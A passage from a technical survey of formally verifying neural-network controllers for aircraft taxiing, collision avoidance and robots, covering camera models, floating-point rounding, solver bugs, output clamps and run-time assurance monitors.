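A wide interval, however, lets large errors through. Suppose a taxiing network has a tolerance of 1 metre and a pattern covers three training images:

| Training image | True distance (m) | Estimate (m) | Error (m) |
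|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4.0 | −3.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 4.0 | 4.3 | 0.3 |

All three errors are well within tolerance. The smallest and largest estimates are −3.5 and 4.3, so the solver checks that the output lies between −4.5 and 5.3. If the aircraft were at −4 metres and the network returned 5 for a new image that satisfied the pattern, the output would pass the check. But the error would be 9 metres, and the estimate would be on the wrong side of the centre line. A controller using that estimate would steer the aircraft farther from the line.

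The check can also reject a correct output. For example, if the aircraft is at 7 metres and the network returns exactly 7, the output lies outside the interval.

One more assumption turns the substitute into a limit on the error. The rule has no exceptions in training, so each training output is within t of the true value, and all the true values lie between m − t and M + t. If the true value for a new input also lies in that interval, the output and the true value can't be farther apart than the width of the interval:

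error < M − m + 2t.

For the three images above, this gives 9.8 metres, which is of little use. For a pattern whose training outputs run from 2.0 to 2.3, it gives 2.3 metres. If all the training outputs are identical, the limit is still twice the tolerance. The solver cannot check the assumption about the true value, so that assumption needs separate support.

Such a proof is therefore hard to interpret without the width M − m. Gopinath and colleagues give the commands for running the airfoil check but do not report the width or whether the proof succeeded.

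### Camera models that supply the true position

An analyst who starts from a position and works out what the camera would see always knows the correct output for that image. Yang and Rinard used this idea in what they describe as the first proof that a network's output is within a stated tolerance for every input of interest. They specify the possible states, such as camera positions, and the observation process that turns a state into an image.

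Their algorithm, Tiler, divides the states into small cells. In each cell, the true value lies between known limits l and u. Tiler finds the range of brightness that each pixel can take anywhere in the cell, which gives a box of images, and a solver computes the smallest and largest network outputs over this box, l′ and u′. The error in the cell is then at most

max(u′ − l, u − l′).

For example, if the true offset is between 2.0 and 2.1 and the output is between 1.8 and 2.6, the error is at most 0.6. The method never gives an error limit of zero, even for a perfect network, because it compares whole ranges. Smaller cells bring the limit closer to the actual maximum error, but there are more of them to check.

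Yang and Rinard tested Tiler on a network that estimates a camera's offset and viewing angle from a computer-drawn road. The scene has a flat road, a centre line, two side lines and an empty sky. They used 960,000 cells, and the solver needed about 15 hours on 40 processors. The largest possible offset error was 12.66 units, or about 63 centimetres at their suggested scale of 5 centimetres per unit. The largest possible angle error was 7.13 degrees.

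For 99 per cent of the states, the proved limit on the offset error was below 2.65 units, or about 13 centimetres. Sampling found an actual error of 9.12 units, so the high worst-case limit is mostly due to the network's own error rather than loose arithmetic.

This is the kind of correctness result that Kadron and colleagues could not get for TinyNet, but it applies to a drawing in which every surface has a fixed brightness and there are no shadows, skid marks or rain. Yang and Rinard also know of no practical way to decide whether their road scene could produce a given picture. They can only check whether the picture falls inside one of the boxes.

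Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, modelled an aircraft approaching a runway and built the camera into the network by writing an ideal pinhole camera as a ReLU network with weights set by hand. Perspective involves dividing by distance, which a ReLU network can't do exactly, so they described the aircraft's state by where the ends of the runway's edge lines appear in the image. The division then happens before the network runs.

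The camera network then computes which pixels each line crosses. This requires comparing the signs of numbers, which ReLUs can do because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The computation uses 68 ReLUs per pixel for each line, or 34,816 for two lines in a picture of 16 by 16 pixels. The landing controller has only 256 hidden neurons, so the camera network makes up most of the combined network.

A solver can treat the camera model and controller as one network whose input is the aircraft's state. Santa Cruz and Shoukry used this combined network to check how much the controller's command could vary within small regions of states, which took an average of 76 seconds per region. The camera model is exact, but only for a noiseless scene of two white lines on black. Santa Cruz and Shoukry acknowledge that real image formation may not fit a model made of linear pieces, and that higher resolution would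 require much more computation.

For real taxiway pictures there is no such exact model. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) finds no established way to describe mathematically the range of images that a system might encounter. The usual alternative is to learn one: engineers train a second network, a generator, to produce an image from a position, and join it to the network they want to check. The position is then an input variable that the solver can use, so the correctness property for distance becomes

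|y₀ − p| ≤ 1,

where p is the true position given to the generator. This is a linear condition on the joined network's input and output.

Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify*, checked a property of this form. Their network estimates a car's distance from a lane marker using pictures of 16 by 16 pixels, and they trained a generator on 10,000 simulator images. They divided the distances and angles into 400 cells and required every estimate to be within 0.25 metres of the true distance:

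| Result | Cells | Share |
|---|---|---|
| proved | 218 | 55% |
| counterexample | 56 | 14% |
| undecided | 126 | 32% |

Each counterexample was a distance and an angle, so an engineer could see where the network failed without inspecting pictures. Many of the counterexamples were close to the marker. The solver, dReal, can handle convolutions and exponentials, so solvers that could in principle accept an ELU network existed before the TaxiNet study. But dReal took 208 hours on a network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons.

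In a second experiment, Serrano and colleagues added breaks of varying width to the line, controlled by an extra input to the generator. They relaxed the tolerance to 0.5 metres and had to redesign the distance network to handle the new images. With this one source of visual variation added, the share of proved cells fell to 37 per cent.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* applies the approach to aircraft taxiing, with the same 128 brightness values as TinyNet. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading plus two numbers for other variation, such as which part of a painted dash is visible, so the solver searches over four numbers instead of 128. The study used the joined network to bound steering angles rather than estimation errors, but the same network could be used for the correctness query above.

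Such proofs hold only for images the generator can produce. Its training images all came from one 200-metre stretch of a simulated runway. Its images had visible flaws when its extra inputs were near the ends of their range of −1 to 1, so the study restricted them to between −0.8 and 0.8. This removes unrealistic images but also reduces the set of images the proof covers.

The study uses a solver to find the closest generated image to each training image, which shows what a generator misses. One generator did badly because it produced only views between the centre-line dashes. A proof based on it would have been valid, but would not have covered images in which a dash was clearly visible. The chosen generator matched the training images much more closely. This comparison can't reveal conditions missing from the training images, and the study leaves other weather and times of day to future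 work. Cai and colleagues also caution that a safety proof based on generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world.

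## Why a completed proof can fail for the deployed controller

When a solver returns "unsatisfiable", it has ruled out every counterexample in a mathematical model of the network. The proof can still fail for the deployed controller because the vehicle runs a program on a processor that rounds numbers, and other code prepares the sensor data that the program receives.

Some of the differences make the proof unsound, so an engineer relies on a statement that is false for the running system. Others limit the proof's scope, so the statement is true but does not cover the situation the vehicle is in. Better arithmetic or an independent checker can fix an unsound proof, but neither extends a true statement to inputs it did not cover.

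### Rounding

In the steering network from earlier sections, the rule "if h₁ and h₂ are off, the command is within tolerance" is true with nothing to spare. At an offset of 1, the error is exactly the permitted 1. Suppose the network runs on a device that rounds the offset to three decimal places, and the true offset is 1.0004:

| | Exact arithmetic | Rounded offset |
|---|---|---|
| Offset the network uses | 1.0004 | 1.000 |
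| h₁ | 0.0004 (on) | 0 (off) |
| Command | −0.0008 | 0 |
| Correct command | −1.0004 | −1.0004 |
| Error | 0.9996 | 1.0004 |

On the device, both neurons are off and the error exceeds 1, so the proved rule is false there. Every pattern has inputs like this, because its region ends where some neuron's sum is zero.

An excess of 0.0004 hardly matters for steering, but when ordinary code picks the best of several scores, a change that small can replace one advisory with another.

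Processors round at almost every operation, and Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this to attack completed proofs. They started with images for which the solver MIPVerify had proved that small changes could not alter the label. They darkened each image until the proof only just succeeded, then used the solver to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the label. Finally, they added random changes of less than a millionth until rounding changed the label.

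In one experiment, researchers looked for pictures that the running network labelled differently from what the solver had proved. They started from 32 pictures in each of two datasets, used five ways of computing convolutions, and found such a picture in 82 of the 320 cases. One convolution method that gives up accuracy for speed accounted for 32 of the 82. In a separate measurement, the output fluctuated although no neuron changed state, so fixing the activation pattern does not remove the problem.

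An attacker had searched for these borderline pictures. The experiment shows that false proofs exist, but it does not measure how often an aircraft would encounter such a picture by chance.

The order of additions can also determine whether a ReLU neuron is on or off. A processor that keeps three significant digits computes 100 + 0.4 − 100 as 0, because 100.4 rounds to 100, but it computes 100 − 100 + 0.4 as 0.4. A neuron with this sum as its input is off in the first case and on in the second. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) used this effect to build a switch, with weights so large that even 64-bit numbers lose the small term. They hid the switch in a digit classifier, which adds one to its answer if the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, so a 3 becomes a 4.

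If each pixel may change by up to 0.1, anyone can trigger the switch in any image, so every test image should have had a counterexample. MIPVerify found counterexamples for 4.38 per cent of the images, the same figure as for the network without the switch, because its calculations lost the small term. The deployed program added that term last and so kept it.

Zombori and colleagues also found that randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion defends against the attack. Accuracy stayed the same, but the huge weights no longer cancelled. About half the time, this permanently disabled the switch. When the switch still worked, the solver found a counterexample for 98.3 per cent of the test images. The researchers expect other numerical attacks to be possible, and this defence may not stop them.

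Even a solver that handles its own rounding safely can be wrong about a program that calculates in a different order. By 2025, researchers had built classifiers that swap their two categories only in a particular computing environment and so mislead every sound verifier they knew of. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that the order is hard to determine because processors add numbers in parallel, libraries choose between convolution algorithms at run time, and optimisers merge neighbouring layers.

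Jia and Rinard reject adding a safety margin to the proof as a fix for rounding error, for instance by proving robustness to changes of 0.1 and relying on it only up to 0.09999. They argue that without a bound on the rounding error, nobody knows whether the margin is large enough. A network can also magnify the error, and they describe one that multiplies a difference of 10⁻⁷ up to scores of ordinary size.

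One fix Jia and Rinard suggest is to restrict the network's activations and weights to coarse steps. If every activation is a multiple of 0.01 and every weight a multiple of 0.1, all products and their sums are multiples of 0.001. Rounding to the nearest multiple then removes any implementation error below 0.0005. However, such networks need different solvers, which Jia and Rinard note that researchers have studied much less.

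### Proving tolerance to error before generating the code

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, first prove how much error a controller can tolerate and then generate code whose error stays below that amount. Their example is a robot that drives towards a wall at speed v from distance p and can choose a new speed at least every T seconds. The robot avoids a collision if p − Tv ≥ 0.

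If the robot can only stop or drive forwards, it cannot tolerate any error, so it has to be able to reverse. At the wall the only safe speed is zero, and the slightest positive error causes a collision. Stopping earlier does not help, because the error can recur at every step until the robot reaches the wall.

No network can fix a fault in the rules for safe control. Teuber and colleagues therefore test the rules first, as a game in which a controller picks a permitted command and an opponent then picks the worst error within a bound δ. The rules pass if the controller always has a safe choice. Passing this test also makes a later failure easier to interpret, because the engineer knows that the rules can tolerate errors up to δ.

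A network f must then satisfy

p − T(f(p) + ε) ≥ 0 for all p ≥ 0 and all ε between −δ and δ.

The error ε is simply one more variable for the solver to search over.

Teuber and colleagues' example controller is the formula v = 9.5 − 1/(0.01(p + 10)), with T = 1. At the wall it gives −0.5, so the robot backs away. If the sensor reads 0.25 too high there, the command rises to about −0.256. A further error of 0.25 in the command raises it to about −0.006, and the robot still backs away, but only barely. They proved the robot safe for distances up to 100, with errors of up to 0.25 in both the sensor reading and the command.

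A program called Daisy then generated fixed-point code, which stores each number as an integer with an agreed position for the binary point. A 32-bit version had a worst-case rounding error of 0.00000537, far smaller than necessary. With an allowed error of 0.25, the code needed at most 17 bits, and the calculation took 30 processor cycles instead of 68.

They applied the method to four networks for cruise control and for VCAS, a system that advises aircraft on vertical manoeuvres to avoid collisions:

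| Network | ReLU neurons | Proof in exact arithmetic | Proof with errors allowed | Code generation | Largest number size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 256 | 2 min | 9 min | 1.5 h | 32 bits |
| Cruise control, three actions | 256 | 59 s | 1 min | 2.0 h | 32 bits |
| VCAS, after "do not climb" | 270 | 19 min | 27 min | 1.7 h | 42 bits |
| VCAS, after "do not descend" | 270 | 16 min | 19 min | 1.8 h | 42 bits |

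Allowing for error made the proofs slower but still practical. It also showed that an earlier cruise-control proof had wrongly assumed that the car could brake at exactly its maximum rate. The control rules from that proof failed in the game, so Teuber and colleagues had to revise them. The VCAS results cover only two of that system's networks, and the full set is unsafe even in exact arithmetic.

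The gains were much smaller than for the robot. Mixing number sizes reduced the total bits by 2 to 6 per cent compared with using one size throughout, and made the code at most 0.7 per cent faster. But this is the only repair discussed here that extends a proof to code for specific hardware, and the networks are about as large as an ACAS Xu network. The method would be hard to apply to TaxiNet because it needs a formula for safe commands in terms of the network's inputs, which are pixels.

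The network proofs are the weakest part of the guarantee because they rely on a solver called nnenum. According to Zombori and colleagues, nnenum's developers deliberately accepted unreliable arithmetic to make it faster.

### Bugs in the solver

Solvers are large programs, and they can have bugs. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted 58 incorrect answers from nnenum, 94 from NeuralSAT, and one from the winner, α,β-CROWN, which got 3,164 right. Vibecheck, the tool written with a coding agent, had none. A new tool called Agate had the most, 955, which its developer partly blames on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The totals include missing counterexamples, so they do not show how many answers were false proofs.

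Verification competitions may miss some false proofs, because a false proof scores as correct if no tool finds a counterexample. In 2023, Marabou reported proofs for every query about a set of image transformers, and no other tool could refute any of them. The organisers later found that the proofs were unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou called.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) recount that episode in *SoundnessBench* and offer a way to catch such errors. They train networks to make a mistake at one chosen input and answer correctly everywhere nearby. They keep an input only if strong automated searches fail to find a counterexample. The query then looks provable to a solver's developers, although the testers know it is not. The collection has 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples.

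A benchmark with hidden counterexamples exposed false proofs from three of the four solvers tested. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each patch of an image by its mean. Both use the library auto_LiRPA, which assumed that neighbouring patches never overlap and gave wrong bounds when they did. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, each tool reported nine proofs in at least one of its settings. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. The two tools' agreement was not independent confirmation, because they shared the faulty code.

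The 2023 version of Marabou also reported false proofs for transformers and for a network with hyperbolic tangent activations. Its developers suspect that its connection to a commercial optimiser is to blame, but the exact cause is unknown. No solver failed on the fully connected ReLU networks, the type closest to TinyNet and ACAS Xu. This is reassuring for the proofs in earlier sections, but passing a test with known answers doesn't show that a solver is free of bugs.

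The competition now includes queries of this kind, as well as 100 logic puzzles with known answers, rewritten as ReLU networks. Kaulen and colleagues noted in 2025 that every SoundnessBench query that year had a counterexample. A developer who read this could have avoided mistakes on that benchmark by never reporting a proof. The 2026 description omits this statement.

Rounding makes it harder to judge disagreements between tools. The organisers used to accept counterexamples that broke the query's limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output misses the required range by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the result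 does not count against a tool that reported a proof.

A more thorough remedy is for the solver to output a proof that a much simpler program can check. In the true steering rule, for example, when both neurons are off, the command is 0 and the error on the positive side is e. The pattern requires 1 − e ≥ 0, while a violation on that side requires e − 1 > 0. Adding the two gives 0 > 0, which is impossible. For a larger query, the solver supplies a multiplier for each inequality, and the checker scales the inequalities, adds them and confirms that the result is a contradiction. A search with many branches needs a list of multipliers for each branch.

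Marabou can produce these certificates for several piecewise-linear activation functions. Its own checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors can occur there too. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a second checker, written in the language Imandra, that uses exact arithmetic. Its code is easier to verify formally, but it runs more slowly. Each certificate system is specific to one solver, and Ladner and colleagues still list mandatory certificates as a long-term goal for the competition.

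A certificate protects against bugs in the search, but it doesn't help if the query describes a different network from the one on the vehicle.

### Conversion and preprocessing

Solvers usually read a network from a file that engineers export from their training software in ONNX, a common exchange format. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the conversion as largely manual and unverified. No tool translates the file back, so engineers prove a property of the export and assume that it holds for the original. The format's documentation can also be misread, because it explains convolution in one sentence, without mathematics, and refers to other software for details. A misreading could result in a valid calculation about a layer that the network does not have, which is what the pooling bug in auto_LiRPA produced.

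The files that specify the property had similar problems. Each solver team wrote its own parser for the competition's VNN-LIB format, and the parsers accepted slightly different syntax. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers. Agate's parser did not yet support strict inequalities, which can determine whether a tie between two scores counts as a violation.

The simplest precaution is to deploy the same file that the solver read. If the hardware needs another conversion, engineers can run recorded inputs through both versions and compare the outputs and neuron states. This would catch a wrong scale factor or a missing layer, but not a difference that appears only on unrecorded inputs.

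Even if the network is converted perfectly, the proof doesn't cover the code that prepares its input. TinyNet's proofs start from 128 brightness values. If a software update changes how the camera picture is resized, those values change, and some may fall outside the box that the solver checked. Such effects can be considerable. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a 6 per cent difference in accuracy for a whole image-recognition pipeline, including camera noise and image processing.

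In principle, a proof could include TinyNet's preprocessing. Cropping and shifting the mean are linear, as are the usual ways of resizing and converting to grey. Averaging the 16 brightest of the 256 pixels in each square is piecewise linear, like a ReLU. But the solver would then have to search over at least 32,768 pixel values instead of 128.

For ACAS Xu, the code that runs before the network also chooses which of the 45 networks to run. There is one network for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The code has to assign every actual time to one of the nine values. If it assigns a time incorrectly, the wrong network runs, and a proof about the right one does not apply.

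### True statements about the wrong inputs

A proved rule can be vacuous, meaning it is true only because no input satisfies its pattern. In the steering network, where h₁ and h₂ are never on together, a solver would prove the rule "if both are on, the command is 1,000". A mistake in the input limits can also make a rule vacuous. For example, if a mix-up of units puts a lower limit above the upper one, no input is allowed and the solver would prove any rule.

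An analyst can easily test whether a proof is vacuous by removing the postcondition and asking the solver for any input that satisfies the pattern and the limits. If none exists, the proof is vacuous. A property can also be uninformative for other reasons, for instance because a clamp already guarantees it.

Sometimes the solver finds an input that no camera could produce, like the picture with two centre lines in the previous section. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a specification should cover only the inputs that occur in operation, but that this set usually has no precise definition. Analysts therefore use small regions around known examples. If the regions are too large, the solver may reject a useful rule because of an impossible picture, and if they are too small, real pictures fall outside them. A completed proof is still true in both cases.

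A harder problem is relating the network's numbers to what they represent, which Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap. They give the example of an input that can only be "yes" or "no", encoded as 0 and 1. Solvers handle a continuous range more easily, so analysts often allow every value from 0 to 1. The solver may then return a counterexample at 0.97, which corresponds to no possible situation.

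They divide a complete argument into three claims:

1. The network has some property, stated in terms of its numerical inputs and outputs.
2. Any network with that property, together with the code that converts its inputs and outputs, has a property stated in real-world terms.
3. Any component with that real-world property makes the whole program meet its requirement.

A network solver proves a claim about the network's numerical inputs and outputs, but engineers also need a claim about the physical system. For TinyNet, the solver might prove an output range for a box of brightness values, while the engineers need a limit on the estimate for every photograph taken from a given stretch of taxiway. To extend the proof to those photographs, someone has to show that they all produce values inside the box. Vehicle, an experimental specification language, lets engineers write down the conversions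 between physical quantities and network values, then continue the argument in Agda, a proof assistant. Cordeiro and colleagues know of no other language that supports this step.

One set of competition queries shows how wide the gap can be. Its networks classify sentences, for example to recognise when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. A separate program turns each sentence into a vector of 30 numbers. For each sentence, researchers generated versions with typing errors and different wording, and drew the smallest box around their vectors. The solver has to prove that the network gives the same answer everywhere in the box. But the box may leave out wordings that nobody generated and include sentences with another meaning. So the proof does not show that the network recognises the question however a user phrases it.

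### Inputs outside the pattern

A rule applies only to inputs that satisfy its pattern. The steering rule for "h₁ and h₂ off" covers only a quarter of the offsets. Outside that quarter, the command may be right, as it is at an offset of 2.5, or wrong, as it is at 4.

The five-neuron rule for TaxiNet matched 13 per cent of the recorded images. Even if someone proved it, the other 87 per cent would need different rules. Prophecy's first-round proofs cover even less, only the part of a pattern inside the recorded boxes. The uncovered inputs are probably skewed towards unusual situations, such as worn markings or a low sun, because patterns with high support come from situations that are common in the recordings.

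More rules help only if they cover inputs that the existing rules miss. Gopinath and colleagues left no gap in their ACAS Xu proofs because the solver could also check the encounters that the patterns missed. The solver cannot yet do this for TaxiNet, so engineers have to decide what the aircraft should do when an image matches no proved pattern.

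## Output limits and overrides written in conventional code

When an image matches no proved pattern, the network still returns an estimate, and ordinary code decides what happens next. The simplest is a clamp, which replaces an out-of-range output with the nearest allowed limit. Override code replaces the network's command with a safe one when some condition holds. Both can guarantee properties that nobody could prove about the network itself, so a proof about the combined system may contain no information about the network.

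### The TaxiNet clamp

Kadron and colleagues found no TaxiNet patterns for the output range because the code already keeps the outputs within 10 metres and 90 degrees. Every recorded image had the label "yes", so the whole dataset fell into one pure leaf. That leaf gives only one rule, with an empty pattern, under which the output is in range for any image.

That rule is true and has the largest possible support, but it is equally true of every other network. A clamp to ±10 computes

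clamp(y) = min(max(y, −10), 10),

which lies between −10 and 10 for every number y. The rule "if σ holds, the clamped output is in range" is therefore true for any pattern σ and any network, including one with random weights. Whoever proves it has checked one line of code. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe the outputs as normalised to the safe range, which could mean a smooth rescaling instead of a cut-off, but the argument is the same for both.

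The line of code that limits the output deserves a check, because it may not catch NaN ("not a number"), the floating-point value that results from operations such as 0/0. Every "greater than" or "less than" comparison with NaN is false, so code that returns 10 if y > 10, −10 if y < −10, and y otherwise passes a NaN to the controller unchanged.

The same method did find violations in TinyNet, which has no activation function on its output layer. Kadron and colleagues extracted a pattern for estimates beyond a limit of 5 metres. The pattern had a support of 259 images, spread over 76 sequences of at most 11 images each.

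### Clamping the steering network

The steering network from earlier sections commands up to 6 in either direction, although the correct command −e never exceeds 4. Clamping its command to ±5 gives:

| Offset e | Command before clamp | Command after clamp | Correct command | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −4 | −4 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.25 | −4.5 | −4.5 | −3.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
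| 3.5 | −5 | −5 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3.75 | −5.5 | −5 | −3.75 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| 4 | −6 | −5 | −4 | 2 | 1 |

The command now always lies between −5 and 5, but the largest error is still 1.5, at e = 3.5, which is above the tolerance of 1. The clamp acts only beyond e = 3.5, so it doesn't correct the out-of-tolerance commands for offsets between 3 and 3.5.

A clamp cannot increase the error if the correct value lies within the limits, because moving an output back to the limit brings it closer to every value inside. If the correct value lies outside the limits, the clamp can increase the error. For example, if an aircraft is 10.5 metres from the line and the network correctly returns 10.5, a clamp at 10 introduces an error of half a metre.

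A tighter clamp would repair the steering network completely. With limits of ±4, the command stays at −4 from e = 3 onwards, and the error falls from 1 at e = 3 to 0 at e = 4. The command is then within tolerance at every offset. This property does depend on the network: one that always commanded 4 would pass through the same clamp unchanged and be wrong by 8 at e = 4. A proof has to cover the network and the clamp together, which a solver can do because

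clamp(u) = ReLU(u + 4) − ReLU(u − 4) − 4

adds only two ReLUs to the network.

If nothing is known about the network, the clamp gives a very loose limit on the error. If the aircraft is within 8 metres of the centre line and the estimate is within 10, the two can differ by up to 18 metres.

### Analysing the output before the clamp

To learn about the network, an analyst can label the raw output instead. The steering network's raw command exceeds 5 in magnitude when h₁ or h₂ is above 2.5. On/off conditions cannot express this limit, because h₁ is already on at every offset above 1, but numeric thresholds give the rule "if h₁ and h₂ are both at most 2.5, the raw command lies within ±5". Linear programs can prove this rule. The clamp never acts where the rule applies, so anything proved about the raw command there also holds for the command that reaches the vehicle.

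Another option is to keep the clamped output and choose a stricter limit, as Kadron and colleagues did with 8 and 5 metres for TinyNet. A clamp at 10 metres changes only estimates beyond 10 metres, so it cannot affect whether an estimate is within 8 metres.

Raw outputs are useful during operation too. A clamp at 10 metres turns estimates of 10.1 and 60 metres into the same value, although the larger one suggests a serious fault. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) lists outputs outside specified bounds among the things a runtime check can look for. Such a check has to run before the clamp, or the clamp code has to record each time it acts.

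The value of this warning depends on where the errors are. If the steering network's offsets are spread evenly from −4 to 4, the ±5 clamp acts at an eighth of them, and the clamped command is out of tolerance at a quarter. Except at e = ±4, the command is out of tolerance whenever the clamp acts, but the clamp doesn't act in half of the out-of-tolerance cases. Engineers should investigate a limit that the network reaches often, especially if the rate rises after a change of camera or airport, but a limit that it never reaches is weak evidence of accuracy.

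### Why an in-range estimate does not keep the aircraft in range

Suppose the aircraft is parallel to the line and 7 metres to its positive side, and the network returns −7 metres with the correct heading. The estimate is in range, so the clamp does not change it. Under the steering law quoted earlier, φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, the correct steering angle is −5.18 degrees. The controller instead commands +5.18 degrees, and the aircraft turns away from the line when it is one metre from the 8-metre limit.

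Clamping the steering angle as well would limit how sharply the aircraft turns, but a gentle turn in the wrong direction also takes it off the taxiway. At 5 metres per second and a heading only 2 degrees off, an aircraft drifts sideways by about 17 centimetres per second and covers that last metre in six seconds. To limit the aircraft's position, the code needs that position as an input and has to predict where a command will lead.

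### Simplex, shields and safety filters

Aviation engineers call this kind of protection run-time assurance. The standard ASTM F3269 covers it for unmanned aircraft whose software includes functions too complex to verify in the usual way. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, some of them from the US Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing, discuss the standard's second revision.

The robot from the previous section, which is safe if p − Tv ≥ 0, can illustrate the main designs. Let T be 1 second, and suppose a network with one neuron sets the speed to v = ReLU(2p − 3) at distance p from the wall. At p = 4 it commands 5, and 4 − 5 is negative, so the override code has to act:

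| Design | What the code does | Speed at p = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | hands control to a simple backup controller, here one that stops | 0 |
| Minimal-change filter | picks the safe command closest to the network's | 4 |
| Shield | picks the command the network ranks highest among the safe ones | 2, if the network ranks 5 first, 2 second and 0 third |

A 1996 report from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute describes the Simplex architecture. Stopping is safe but may be too cautious, and the other two designs keep more of the network's behaviour. A shield would suit ACAS Xu because its five scores already rank every advisory, so the code could issue the best-scoring one that passes a safety check.

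Authors use these terms differently. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, use "shielding" for choosing among permitted actions, as in the table. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, call override code a shield if engineers derive it from a simplified model with finitely many states, and a safety filter if it works on the original, usually continuous, states.

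All these designs need a safe set that is stricter than the limits. An aircraft 7.9 metres from the line and moving quickly outwards has not yet broken the 8-metre limit, but no command can stop it from doing so. The code must therefore keep the vehicle in a control-invariant set, meaning a set of acceptable states that each have at least one command that keeps the vehicle in the set.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, distinguish two ways to do this. In the explicit approach, engineers work out the set in advance, and the code tests whether the predicted next state is in it. In the implicit approach, the code simulates the backup taking over after the network's command, and permits the command only if the simulated path stays within the limits. For a balancing pendulum, Hamilton and colleagues simulate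 up to 100 steps, or five seconds, before every command. The implicit approach avoids computing the set but takes more processing time. A simulation of limited length also can't show that the system stays safe afterwards unless it ends in a state already known to be safe.

### What the guarantee assumes

The safety argument for an override is an induction over time. The vehicle starts in the safe set. At each step, the code checks whether the network's command keeps the vehicle there and, if not, substitutes one that does. The vehicle therefore stays in the set forever, whatever the network computes, so the argument requires no proof about the network.

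Each step depends on premises about the rest of the system, and the robot shows how they fail:

- The vehicle model must be right. If the code runs every 1.25 seconds instead of every second, the filtered speed of 4 takes the robot 5 units forward, and it hits the wall.
- The state must be right. If the robot is at 3.5 and the sensor reads 4, the same speed causes a collision.
- The backup must work in time. A heavier robot that needs 5 units to stop from a speed of 5 will hit the wall if its backup takes over at a distance of 4.
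- The override must keep running when the rest of the software fails. In a NASA flight-test design for drones over cities, Ancel (2024) describes run-time assurance that executes independently of the autopilot it guards. It can start a contingency manoeuvre automatically or through the pilot.

Getting the vehicle model right is difficult even in simulation. Prebet and colleagues used a standard case study in which a network drives a car behind or ahead of another on a single lane. They proved which accelerations are safe, allowing reaction time and braking force to vary within bounds. They also found that the simulator supplied with the case study did not match its written specification. They tried to correct the mismatches, but still found many unsafe decisions in two networks trained in that simulator.

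An override built from the written specification would have the same weakness, because its guarantee would not cover a car that moves differently. Justified Speculative Control, a shielding method that Prebet and colleagues describe, also monitors whether the surroundings behave as the model predicts. This monitoring can reveal that the guarantee no longer applies, but it doesn't provide a new one.

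### When the state comes from the network

The premise about the state is especially hard to meet for taxiing, because an override needs the aircraft's position and TaxiNet is there to supply it. Suppose the code halts the aircraft when it is more than 6 metres from the line. If the true distance is 7 metres and TaxiNet returns 1, the same error makes the controller steer too little and keeps the override from halting the aircraft. This is less of a problem for ACAS Xu, because its inputs are measurements taken before the network runs.

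Păsăreanu and colleagues describe this difficulty and offer a way to build a monitor from the estimates alone. Their simplest model has three strips of taxiway, three ranges of heading and three commands: left, right and straight. The aircraft starts in the middle strip, parallel to the line. The command depends only on the estimate, and a given command always moves the modelled aircraft the same way. The sequence of estimates therefore determines where the aircraft has gone, even if the estimates are wrong.

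The monitor in effect does dead reckoning from the aircraft's known starting position, using each estimate to work out the controller's next command and update the position. After one right turn, for example, the aircraft is in the right-hand strip and pointing outwards, so only a left turn is safe. Six of the nine possible estimates would lead to a different command, and the monitor aborts if it receives any of them.

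This three-strip monitor needs seven states. A version with 101 strips needs 301, and a program built it in about 82 seconds. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a second program to confirm that the three-strip monitor keeps the modelled aircraft within its limits. But the guarantee assumes that the aircraft's start is known exactly and its motion is perfectly predictable, so a crosswind or a slipping wheel could move the real aircraft away from its predicted position without the monitor detecting it. The probability of an abort also approaches 1 as the trip gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

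### A taxiing demonstration with independent sensors

The other solution is to get the position from a different source. Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace did this with partners from Stanford, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota. According to Collins Aerospace, the demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, in which a network steers by the centre line, as TaxiNet does. Three conventional programs estimate the distance from the line:

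| Monitor | Method | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | adds up measured velocity over time | by default |
| Computer vision | finds the centre line with edge and pattern detection | if GPS is unavailable or less accurate |
| Inertial | adds up measured acceleration over time | if neither of the others is available |

One component selects the estimate with the highest confidence, and another predicts where the aircraft would stop and issues a NORMAL, SLOW or HALT command. SLOW shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft does not have to halt on the runway whenever an estimate is uncertain. A fourth monitor checks whether the current image resembles the training data, which helps the system determine when to resume after a SLOW or HALT. The team generated the selector and the command logic from formal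 specifications, with proofs of correctness.

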